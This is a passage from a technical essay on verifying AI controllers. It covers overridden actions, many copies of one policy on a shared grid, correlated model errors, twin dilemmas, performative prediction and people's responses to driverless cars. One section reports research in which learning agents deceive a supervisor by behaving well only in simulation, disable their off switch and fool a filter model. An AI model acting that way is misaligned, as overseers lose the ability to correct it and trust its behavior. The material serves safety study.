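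The theorem is of limited use to a safety verifier. It assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite would do. Everitt and colleagues also warn that a realistic agent with the wrong goals will resist its designers' attempts to correct them. A controller that maximises trading profit could keep that goal and still charge a strained grid. It is safer to store the policy and the filter where the controller can't write to them. In the pendulum experiment, for example, the network ran in a separate virtual machine with no direct access to the motor or sensors.

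### Training an agent whose actions somebody overrides

A filter can also influence what an AI learns. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this with modified-action Markov decision processes. These add a function P_A(a | π, s) to an ordinary Markov decision process, giving the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can represent a filter, a human supervisor or a damaged motor. Verifying such a system requires replacing π with P_A in the formula for a run, but the world model stays the same.

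Langlois and Everitt compared four learning algorithms that treat later actions differently. Q-learning values an action as if the best available actions will follow. Virtual Sarsa values it as if the policy's own choices will follow, without any overrides. Empirical Sarsa uses the later actions actually taken, including overrides. Evolution strategies compare only the total rewards of whole policies.

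In the main experiment, an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real, but 10% of the time it gets the option it didn't choose. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. Whenever the agent enters the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. The average rewards below follow from these values.

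| Algorithm | Task chosen | Where it tries to cheat | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Both | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Both | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Both | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Only in reality | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa behaved as if the supervisor didn't exist and were caught every time. Empirical Sarsa allowed for overrides at later steps but not at the current one, so it avoided the supervised task without hiding its cheating. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which deceives the supervisor by behaving well in the simulation. Always choosing the real task and working honestly would have earned 1.8. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest rewards may be the best to have, because they make the flaw in the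 reward obvious.

Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In a second test, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left their off switch alone, while the other two learned to disable it. But in a third test, where drinking whisky made an agent's later movements unreliable, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it and the other two avoided it. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which re-analyses the model, notes that ignoring how overrides work is generally suboptimal for the agent.

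Designers can get good behavior in both tests by recording the whisky's effect as part of the world's response to a command, as with the restarting battery controller. Q-learning then learns to avoid whisky and still ignores the off switch. Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only if the override depends on the action the policy chose in the current state, so it would not work for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

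In the main experiment, the supervisor ran the actual policy but in the wrong situation. A verifier with the policy's code can evaluate the policy on histories from the real task, where it openly cheats. A shield would check the real action, so the agent would gain nothing by behaving well in a simulation. But the shield's test has to be reliable. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which the filter was a trained model, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled it.

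## When other copies of the same system are in the world

A company that has verified one battery controller will probably install it in many places. Each controller is then part of the others' environment. An action-conditioned world model takes one controller's actions as inputs, but it can still include a prediction of the same policy running on other machines.

### Ten batteries on one line

Suppose ten batteries share a power line that can carry 60 MW. Each feeds in 10 MW when it discharges, so the line overloads when seven or more discharge at once. Each battery discharges 30% of the time.

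An engineer might write a world model for battery 1 alone. When that battery discharges, the line overloads if at least six of the other nine are discharging too. If those nine act independently, the probability of this is

P(overload | discharge) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.025,

where k runs from 6 to 9 and C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k batteries out of nine. The result looks like a fact about the line, but the 0.3 in the formula is a fact about the policy. If the company installs a new policy that discharges half the time, the same entry rises to about 0.25. Battery 1 takes the same action after the same history, yet what follows depends on which policy chose the action, so the screening-off condition fails. It fails here even if nobody has studied the policy.

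The assumption of independence may also be wrong. Suppose the policy is deterministic and discharges whenever the regional electricity price is above a threshold, which happens 30% of the time. All ten controllers see the same price, so whenever battery 1 discharges, the other nine do too, and the probability of overload is 1. The chance of an overload at any given moment is 0.3, compared with about 0.011 if the batteries acted independently. The average load is 30 MW in both cases, and the difference would not show up in battery 1's log of actions.

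A randomised trial on battery 1 would mislead the engineer in another way. If a coin flip decides whether battery 1 discharges, the line overloads 30% of the time either way, because the other nine batteries are enough to overload it. The trial correctly shows that battery 1's action makes no difference, but changing the policy on all ten machines could still prevent every overload.

### Verifying all the copies together

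The repair is to make every copy's action an input. The world model becomes

P(o | h, a₁, a₂, …, a₁₀),

which describes the line and says nothing about the policy. The verifier then attaches the same policy to each input:

π(a₁ | h₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × … × π(a₁₀ | h₁₀),

where h₁ is what copy 1 has seen, h₂ is what copy 2 has seen, and so on. If every history contains the same price and the policy is deterministic, this product gives probability 1 to a single combination of actions, in which either all ten batteries discharge or none do. Ten batteries with two actions each have 1,024 combinations, but the line responds only to the number discharging, so the table needs just 11 rows.

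The product assumes that copies randomise independently given their histories. Copies that start from the same random seed draw the same random numbers, so the history must include the seed.

Working with the joint system also shows how to fix the policy. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that two users who run the same deterministic algorithm on the same input get the worst possible result in a game that rewards different actions. The batteries therefore need different inputs or some randomness. If each battery independently discharges with probability 0.4 when the price is high, the chance of an overload at those times falls from 1 to 0.055. Numbering the batteries and having only 1 to 6 discharge when the price is high works better, because the line then carries its full 60 MW and never overloads. All ten still run the same policy,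 which now takes the battery's number as an input.

### An unknown number of copies

The company may not know how many batteries will eventually join the line. Six can never overload it, but twenty that each discharge independently 30% of the time overload it about 39% of the time. A policy that ignores the other batteries therefore can't be safe for every number of them. A policy that lets a battery discharge only while it holds one of six tokens might be safe for any number, but engineers would need to prove that the token scheme never issues a seventh token.

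Parameterised verification deals with questions of this kind, where a proof must cover every possible number of copies. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) surveys the problem for copies of one finite-state program. The verifier must decide whether, for some number of copies, one of them could reach an unsafe state. No algorithm can decide this in general if the copies have identities and can send messages to their left and right neighbors. A row of such copies can simulate a computer's memory, one copy per cell, so the question becomes as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do.

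An algorithm does exist for anonymous copies, but it can be extremely slow. When copies communicate by broadcasting to all the others, the worst-case time grows faster than any primitive recursive function, including towers of exponents whose height grows with the size of the program. When copies share a memory that one of them at a time can lock, the memory needed to solve the problem grows exponentially in the worst case. Numbering the batteries therefore works well for ten of them but can make it much harder to find a proof that covers every possible number of batteries.

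Sometimes a proof for a few copies is enough. A cutoff is a number of copies large enough that checking systems up to that size shows whether a property holds for all sizes. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) notes that every system of the kind it studies has a cutoff for any safety property, but that the cutoff may be too large to use. In one of the paper's examples, a process can reach the critical state only if there are at least 16 processes, so tests with up to 15 would find nothing wrong.

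In *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell extend these methods to agents that perceive the world through a neural network. They replace a crowd of any size with one abstract agent, which records which states and actions occur in the crowd but not how many copies are in each. Their test case is a game in which a colony loses health unless an agent guards it, and guarding reduces the guard's own health. All the agents share one small network. Kouvaros and colleagues proved that two copies on their own cannot both survive for three steps, but that in any group of three or more, at least two can.

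Their method would not work for the power line, because the abstract agent leaves out the difference between six and seven discharging batteries. It also covers only a fixed number of steps. Even for a known number of neural agents with memory, *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) shows that verification over unlimited time is undecidable in general. All these results concern what can happen, so they could support a claim that a seventh token never appears, but not a claim that overloads have a probability below 0.005. If a controller can start new copies of itself, the number of copies is no longer a fixed parameter, and the model has to include starting a copy as an action.

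### Why copies act alike

Copies can act alike because they receive the same inputs, send each other messages, or follow the same rule. An engineer can tell these causes apart by asking what would happen if somebody forced battery 1 to stay idle.

If the batteries share only a price signal, forcing battery 1 to stay idle doesn't change what the other nine do, but it can if they also exchange messages. Suppose each battery announces that it is discharging, and the others hold back once they have heard six announcements. Keeping battery 1 idle then lets another battery discharge in its place. A message is an output of one copy and an input to another, so it belongs in both the action channel and the histories. The line's voltage can also serve as a message if discharging raises it and the other controllers measure it.

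Learned messages are hard to analyse because nobody designed their meaning. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) studied teams of five to seven drones that had learned to coordinate by sending signals. They trained decision trees to imitate the drones' networks and checked the trees against 18 properties. The trees satisfied 16, including a 1% limit on the probability of collision, which was 0.3%. The proofs apply to the trees, and Farooq and Iqbal rely on tests to show that the results carry over to the original networks.

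Copies can also agree without any communication or changing signal. Two identical programs working on the same problem in sealed rooms give the same answer because they perform the same calculation. Forcing one to answer differently would not affect the other. Philosophers disagree about what a program in one of these rooms should do.

### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

David Lewis gives a simple version of the problem. Two prisoners in separate rooms can each take $1,000 or leave it. Each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000.

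| | Twin leaves the $1,000 | Twin takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| You leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 each | You get $0, twin gets $1,001,000 |
| You take the $1,000 | You get $1,001,000, twin gets $0 | $1,000 each |

Leaving the money is called cooperating and taking it is called defecting. Suppose the other prisoner is your twin, a replica who is 99% likely to choose as you do. The causal answer is to take the money, because your choice has no effect on your twin's and taking it always leaves you $1,000 richer. The evidential answer is to leave it, because your choice is strong evidence of your twin's. People who leave the money get $990,000 on average and people who take it get $11,000, as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin in place of the predictor.

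*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) argues that the two dilemmas are one problem. *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* (Woodward) rejects this. Lewis would take the $1,000 however alike the prisoners were. He also points out that the twin can be a poor copy, because the two answers differ whenever its reliability is above 0.5005, the threshold already found for the predictor.

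As in Newcomb's problem, a verifier doesn't have to choose between the answers, because installing a policy on both machines causes both actions. Each copy gets $1,000,000 if the policy leaves the money and $1,000 if it takes it.

The verifier still has to know how many machines a change affects. An owner who can modify only one of the two programs gains $1,000 by making it take the money, but this costs the other owner $1,000,000. Each owner therefore has a reason to change their own program, and a verdict on the shared policy holds only while both keep using it.

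The specification also has to count the effects on everybody else. If the twins set prices for two rival shops, they could cooperate by keeping prices high, and the policy with the best result for the copies would be bad for customers.

### How alike current models are

Using AI models from different companies is an obvious way to make failures more independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They compared the answers that 71 language models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, and that 349 models gave to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared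 with 13% by chance.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Accurate models were also more likely to do so, even when their companies and architectures differed, so models' remaining errors may become more alike as they improve. Two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

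In a simulated job market, each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of the agreement between the models is justified, since some applicants are less suitable, but an estimate that assumed independence would still be too low by a factor of about 60.

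Errors on test questions are only indirect evidence about actions. Ballestero and colleagues measured choices that depend on what somebody else chooses. In November 2025 they gave 16 models open-ended tasks such as naming a city or a color, 50 times for each of 12 topics. The first version had no other player, the second rewarded matching another player's answer, and the third rewarded giving a different one. They ran the same experiment with 301 people. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

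| Pair | No other player | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Any two models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing, which the batteries need to do. One model, Gemma3-27B, agreed with its copy 93% of the time even when the task rewarded different answers. The models did have other answers available, since agreement between copies fell to 12% when Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list 100 valid answers and pick one at random. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy changed agreement by only about two percentage points.

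Newer models may be better at this. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (*Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, 2026) told 13 models that the other players were running the same model, then had them play a single round without communicating. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for the game's worst symmetric equilibrium. The strongest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 1 in five of seven kinds of two-player game. Several smaller models did well in games that rewarded matching choices but scored below −0.5 in games where the players had to choose differently. Each instance played as either Player 1 or Player 2, and the stronger models may have used this difference as the batteries use their numbers.

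Larger groups did worse. In games with four to six copies and two actions, eight of the 11 smaller models scored below 0 when the players had to avoid overloading a shared resource. With three actions, nearly all the scores were below 0. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't run these tests on the two strongest models because of the cost, so the results for pairs may not carry over to ten batteries.

### Cooperation that depends on similarity

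Copies may also behave differently when they know they are copies. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) study policies that receive a single noisy number for how different they are. Suppose each policy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. Each policy cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than its threshold. The number is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy.

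If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose one owner tries to gain by lowering a threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so the changed policy cooperates 80% of the time and the unchanged one 90%. The owner who made the change gets

3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.9

on average, which is less than the original 3. The owner gains by defecting but loses more because the other policy responds to the difference. This removes the incentive to modify one copy that was present in the twins' dilemma.

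Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, any outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee for themselves can be stable in this way. They analyse how the owners choose policies rather than how the agents choose actions, which avoids the dispute between causal and evidential reasoning. In experiments with neural networks on a more complex version of the game, ordinary training generally ended in mutual defection. Networks that were first pretrained to do well against exact copies and against random opponents, then trained against each other, reached partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs.

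Language models already respond to similarity scores without special training. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six of them always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. In their written reasoning, some models treated the other player as a separate decision-maker, as in the causal answer, while others used the score as the probability that both players would choose alike.

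A meaningless score can still affect whether a model cooperates. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses. Anyone who controls the score can therefore change what such a model does, so a verifier has to treat the score as an input that might be false.

The wording of the prompt also affects how a model treats a supposed copy of itself. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a 20-round game in which they could contribute up to 10 points per round to a shared pool. When both players had instructions to favor the common good, falsely telling GPT-4o that it was playing against itself reduced its contribution by 2.3 points per round. With reworded instructions and no reminders of the rules, the reduction was 0.5 points.

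### Later versions and fine-tuned variants

Ten machines rarely receive an update at the same moment, so for a while some run the old version and some the new one. If the verifier has the code for both, it can attach each version to the machines that run it. But a mixture of two safe versions can be unsafe, so the verifier has to check every mixture that can occur during the update. Suppose the old version discharges batteries 1 to 6 when the price is high. To spread the wear, the new version discharges batteries 5 to 10 instead on even-numbered days. Each version is safe if all ten batteries run it. But if engineers have updated only batteries 6 to 10 by an even-numbered day, all ten discharge at once when the price is high.

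The other machines may also belong to companies that don't share their code. Attaching the known policy π to all of them is then an approximation. If each of k near-copies differs from π with probability at most δ at each of n steps, whatever it has seen, then

real risk ≤ risk if every copy ran π + k × n × δ.

With nine near-copies and three steps, a limit of 0.005 requires δ below about 0.0002, even if π has no risk of its own. Current evidence of similarity falls far short of showing this. Kim and colleagues found that a Llama model and a closely related version with added vision gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. That figure is an average over test questions, whereas δ has to hold in every situation the copies might meet. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between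 generations of models, so an update may change behavior that the other copies rely on.

Kundu and colleagues prove a similar result for groups of agents that expect each other to change strategy together. If each of the others would follow a change with probability b, a stable strategy for n players can fall short of the best shared one by up to 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range of possible payoffs. For b = 0.97, the maximum shortfall is 3% with two players and 24% with ten.

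Assuming that near-copies always act exactly alike can underestimate how often the batteries overload the line. If the batteries all acted alike and each discharged 30% of the time, the line would overload 30% of the time. But if seven batteries, chosen at random each time, discharged together 3/7 of the time and none discharged otherwise, each would still discharge 30% of the time, and the line would overload 43% of the time. If engineers know only how often each battery discharges, the verifier has to use the 43% figure. A switch on the line that connects at most six batteries at once would prevent the overload whatever policies they ran.

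## When people and institutions respond to what they expect the AI to do

A verifier can run the code of other battery controllers, but it has no such code for the people who deal with those controllers. Grid operators, pedestrians and regulators act on what they expect an AI to do, sometimes before it has done anything. An action-conditioned world model can include some of these responses but not others, depending on how people learned what to expect.

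### Responses to actions and responses to the policy

Suppose the grid's operator owns a reserve plant that runs only when the grid is strained. Discharging the battery on a strained grid has a 0.01 risk of blackout if the plant is open, as in the original table, and a 0.03 risk if it is closed.

An operator who closes the plant after seeing the battery discharge under strain ten times in a row is responding to actions. The ten discharges are part of the history, so the table can give a risk of 0.01 before the closure and 0.03 after it. The operator would do the same if a controller that acted at random happened to discharge the battery ten times, so the screening-off condition holds.

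Suppose the operator instead reads the controller's code beforehand, as in the earlier examples of reserve cuts, and closes the plant at once. The chance that the grid becomes strained in time to fail is still 0.36, so the careful policy's three-step risk rises from 0.0036 to 0.36 × 0.03 = 0.0108. This is more than twice the limit of 0.005, although the policy is the same. The history at the start is the same for every controller, so it gives the model no information about whether the plant is open.

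Engineers can find out which kind of response they face by imagining two policies that have produced the same history and are about to take the same action. If people would treat the two policies differently, a single action-conditioned table must be wrong about at least one of them. People might be able to tell them apart from test results, published rules, the system's reputation or access to the system.

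Starting the model earlier turns some of these cases into responses to actions. If the operator's expectations come from a month of factory tests, the history can begin with the first test, and the controller's behavior in the tests becomes an input like any other. This also works for a reputation that the controller earned by its past behavior. It doesn't work for an operator who has the code, because the operator can learn from it what the controller would do in situations that have never come up.

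### Recording beliefs in the state

Engineers can also add people's beliefs to the state. If b stands for what the operator expects the battery to do, the condition becomes

P(o | h, a, b, π) = P(o | h, a, b).

There is now one table for an operator who expects discharging and another for an operator who doesn't, and each works for every policy. This holds only if the operator learns about the policy during the run only from the recorded history. An auditor's report on the code halfway through the run would break the condition again, unless the model recorded the report's effect on b.

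The verifier still needs to know what the operator believes at the start, and that depends on the policy:

risk(π) = Σ P(b | π) × (risk of π if the operator starts with belief b),

where the sum runs over the possible beliefs. Suppose the careful policy has led the operator to expect discharging with probability w. Its risk is then 0.0036 × (1 − w) + 0.0108 × w, which stays within the limit only if w is below about 0.19. An engineer who used the operator's beliefs about the previous controller could easily set w to zero and approve the policy by mistake.

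So adding beliefs to the state moves the policy's influence to the period before deployment, and the model still has to account for it. Engineers can sometimes measure the effect instead of modeling it, by waiting until the operator has read the code and then checking whether the plant is open. But this check doesn't show how the operator will respond to the next controller.

### Two precedents from economics

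Economists encountered the same problem when governments used statistical models to choose policies. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the relationships in such models depend on people's expectations, which depend on the policy in force. A new policy can therefore change the relationships the government relied on to choose it.

Suppose unemployment, in percent, equals 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation), because unexpectedly high prices lead firms to hire. When people expect 2% inflation, a temporary rise to 6% lowers unemployment to 3%. A statistician who fitted a line to data from such years would predict that permanent 6% inflation keeps unemployment at 3%. But once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%. The battery table has the same weakness if engineers estimated the 0.01 while a less careful controller was running, because the operator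 may have kept the plant open only because of that controller.

Lucas's critique encouraged economists to build models from things that a change of policy leaves alone, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and to work out people's responses from those. For the battery, this means modelling the operator's reasons. Suppose the plant is worth its cost only if it lowers the blackout risk on a strained grid by more than 0.05. If the battery discharges, the plant lowers the risk from 0.03 to 0.01, which is not enough. If the battery charges, suppose it lowers the risk from 0.40 to 0.10, which is plenty. For an operator who expects charging with probability q, the reduction is

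0.02 × (1 − q) + 0.30 × q = 0.02 + 0.28q,

so the plant stays open if q is above about 0.107. This rule covers controllers that nobody has run yet, provided that the operator really does reason this way.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a further difficulty, called time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The best policy to announce may no longer be the best to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it says it will not pay for flood defences. If people build there anyway, defending the houses becomes worthwhile. People who foresee this build despite the announcement.

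The battery's owner is in a similar position. If the controller charged 11% of the time on a strained grid, the operator would keep the plant open and the risk would be 0.36 × (0.01 + 0.09 × 0.11) ≈ 0.0072. That is lower than the 0.0108 under the careful controller, which would lead the operator to close the plant. But once the operator has paid to keep the plant open for the year, the owner can reduce the risk to 0.0036 by switching to the careful controller. An operator who expects the switch will close the plant from the start.

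Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments often do better by following fixed rules than by choosing the best action each time. Code that the operator can inspect, and that the owner can't change without notice, would be such a rule. Charging dangerously on purpose is still a poor way to keep a power plant open, and a risk of 0.0072 is over the limit anyway. Paying the operator to keep the plant open would reduce the risk to 0.0036.

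### Stable and optimal policies

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges high interest to an applicant it considers risky, which makes the applicant more likely to default. In the paper's notation, D(θ) is the data that result when people use a model with parameters θ. The model θ is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average error on D(θ). It is performatively optimal if no other model θ′ would have a lower average error on D(θ′) than θ has on D(θ).

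A biased coin shows the difference. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ, where 0.5 + θ is the forecast. (In the full example, half the coins lean the other way by the same amount.) The stable forecast is 0.75, because it makes the true probability 0.75. The optimal forecast is about 0.83, although it makes the true probability only about 0.77. This forecast is slightly too high, but it makes the coin more predictable, and the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. Accurately predicting the world that results from a model's forecasts is therefore a different aim from minimizing the model's average error.

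*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends these definitions to policies that can change both the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next. For the battery, the definitions compare different entries in the table below.

| Behavior on a strained grid | Risk with plant open | Risk with plant closed | Operator's response | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
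| Always discharges | 0.0036 | 0.0108 | Closes it | 0.0108 |
| Charges 11% of the time | 0.0072 | 0.025 | Keeps it open | 0.0072 |
| Always charges | 0.036 | 0.144 | Keeps it open | 0.036 |

Always discharging is stable because it leads the operator to close the plant, and it is still the safest of the three policies when the plant is closed. Charging 11% of the time is the optimal policy of the three because it results in the lowest risk. But it isn't stable, because with the plant open the owner would do better to discharge every time.

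A verifier can accept a policy that is neither stable nor optimal, as long as the resulting risk is below the limit. None of the three policies here meets that requirement. Stability matters mainly because developers retrain their systems. If the owner retrained the 11% controller on a year of data in which the plant was open, the training would remove the dangerous charging, and the operator would then close the plant.

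A stable policy can also look better than it is. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable predictor brings about can't refute the claim that the predictor is the best. Similarly, the careful controller's log would show that discharging was the right choice every time, but would contain no data on how the grid would behave with the plant open.

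### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which repeated retraining leads to a stable model. The data must not shift by more than ε for each unit of change in the parameters. The error measure must also be smooth, with a constant β that limits how fast its slope can change, and must curve upwards by at least c everywhere. If

ε < c/β,

each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/c, which is less than 1, so the models converge. In the coin example, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching 0.25.

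Retraining can fail if any of these conditions doesn't hold. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever, much like a forecaster trying to predict the contrary controller.

Under related conditions, every stable model lies within 2Lε/c of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the error can change with the data. This bound can be large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one.

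For policies, Mandal and colleagues prove convergence by adding a penalty that discourages a policy from concentrating on a few combinations of state and action. This makes the best policy change more gradually as the world changes. The size of the penalty, λ, must satisfy

λ > 12 S^(3/2) × (2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and εᵣ and εₚ limit how strongly the rewards and the transition probabilities respond to the policy. With three states, γ = 0.99, εₚ = 0.01 and rewards that don't respond at all, λ has to exceed about 935 million. If each reward is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 100, so the penalty would swamp it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and retraining may well settle down with a much smaller penalty. For the battery's operator, however, the theorem doesn't apply with any penalty, because a tiny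 change in q near 0.107 closes a whole plant.

Recent work tries to remove these restrictions. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier methods as aiming for a stable policy, and aims for the optimal one instead. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, allows the world to respond abruptly and looks for a stable mixture of policies. The learner draws one policy from this mixture at the start of each episode.

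Randomising between forecasts helps in the example where forecasts alternated. Suppose the forecaster picks at random between one half and a number just below it. The outcome is then 0 half the time and 1 the other half, and no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on those outcomes. Mandal notes that randomising predictions this way makes stability possible however abruptly the world responds.

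For policies, he proves this only for a weaker property called local stability, which compares actions mainly in the situations that the deployed policies reach. In his counterexample, an agent has to survive a chain of states to earn its reward, and a mixture can be exactly locally stable even though another policy would do much better. To get close to full stability, he assumes a limit on how far any policy can shift the transition probabilities. This assumption allows abrupt shifts, so the operator's threshold fits it. But some shortfall remains no matter how long the learning lasts, and he proves that no algorithm learning from ordinary runs can always avoid it.

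These results also assume that the world responds to the policy drawn for each episode. An operator can't reopen a power plant each morning to suit that day's controller, so they would have to respond to the mixture of policies as a whole. Learning may be slow, because the bound on the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of deployments. Halving the bound takes four times as many deployments, and each one exposes real people to a policy that may be unsafe.

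### How people behave around driverless cars

Pedestrians can learn to anticipate how driverless cars will behave. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) uses game theory to study who gives way at crosswalks. He treats crossing the street as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield but both want to avoid a collision. Pedestrians are careful around human drivers, who might be distracted or aggressive. If they know that a driverless car will always avoid the risk of a collision, they can step out whenever they like. According to UC Santa Cruz, where he worked, Millard-Ball also concluded that this disadvantage could slow driverless cars down in cities and discourage people from adopting them.

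This is a prediction from a model, and the evidence about pedestrians is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises two earlier studies. In a virtual-reality experiment with 60 people, participants hesitated before crossing in front of a driverless car and took longer to cross. In an Australian survey of 493 people, respondents were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of a driverless car than one with a human driver. People may behave differently on a real street than they did in virtual reality or said they would in a survey.

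Drivers have been easier to study on real roads. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) reviews several field tests. In one with 18 participants, drivers accepted smaller gaps around automated cars than around other cars. In another, people followed an automated car differently only when they could see that it was automated. An action-conditioned model that recorded only the cars' positions and speeds would miss the second effect.

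Chung and colleagues also analysed 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo's cars. They classified a larger share of the automated cars as cooperative than of the human-driven cars, but the payoffs rarely matched those of a game of chicken. They caution that the recordings contain inaccuracies and present the study mainly as a demonstration of their method. Lane changes also differ from crosswalks, so the result doesn't directly contradict Millard-Ball's model.

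Some of the human responses that researchers observe are to the AI's actions. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) found that people in a driving simulator drove differently depending on whether an automated car yielded, refused to yield or adjusted to them. But *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes a study arguing that drivers' reactions depend on their trust in the technology rather than on how the car drives. The 2024 paper also reports doubts about the finding that people follow automated cars more closely, because the cars collect the data themselves and drive in ways that could explain the difference.

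An economic experiment separates the two kinds of response more clearly. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared players in Japan and the United States. In one game, the first player could choose to trust the second. After seeing that move, the second player could either share the gains, giving each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player nothing.

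| Second players who shared | First player human | First player AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 66% | 56% |

The first player took the same action in every case, but people in the United States responded very differently when that player was an AI. Most of them (83%) had predicted that the AI would cooperate rather than act selfishly, and they reported little guilt about exploiting it. Players in Japan reported considerably more guilt, and the difference between human and AI partners there was too small to be statistically significant.

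A verifier's world model therefore needs an input for whether people know they are dealing with an AI. The results also show a difficulty with Lucas's remedy. A model of the second player that included only money would predict the same choice in every cell of the table, and a model fitted to American players would be wrong about Japanese players.

People's expectations can also outlast the policy that created them. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) reports that Waymo had been making its famously polite cars "confidently assertive". A Waymo manager said that overly passive cars become disruptive and that the change was necessary to expand in San Francisco. A car startled one pedestrian by starting to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. In the earlier battery mismatch, where the operator expects careful control but gets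 constant charging, the risk is 0.144 with the plant closed.

### Relying on the system

People who supervise an AI may also pay less attention once they expect it to behave well. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* followed people who commuted for six to eight weeks in cars that could steer and control their speed but still needed a driver to watch the road. On one randomly chosen day each week, the researchers told the drivers not to use the automation.

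Choosing the days at random helps separate the effect of the automation from differences in traffic or weather. But like the earlier trial of careful and aggressive driving styles, this design would miss a slow adaptation present on both kinds of day, such as a general loss of attention. Measuring that would require a second group of drivers who never had the automation.

In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), users' initial worries tended to fade after trouble-free rides, and part of their trust came from government regulation. A safety certificate could therefore change the behavior it was meant to assess. If the grid's operator would close the plant after learning that the controller had passed verification, the verifier should calculate the risk with the plant closed. A display on a car can have a similar effect. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5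 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports a survey of 153 people in which 41% said they would wait for a driverless car to stop before crossing in front of it. This fell to 30% when the car had an external display to communicate with pedestrians.

### A company's decision not to release a model

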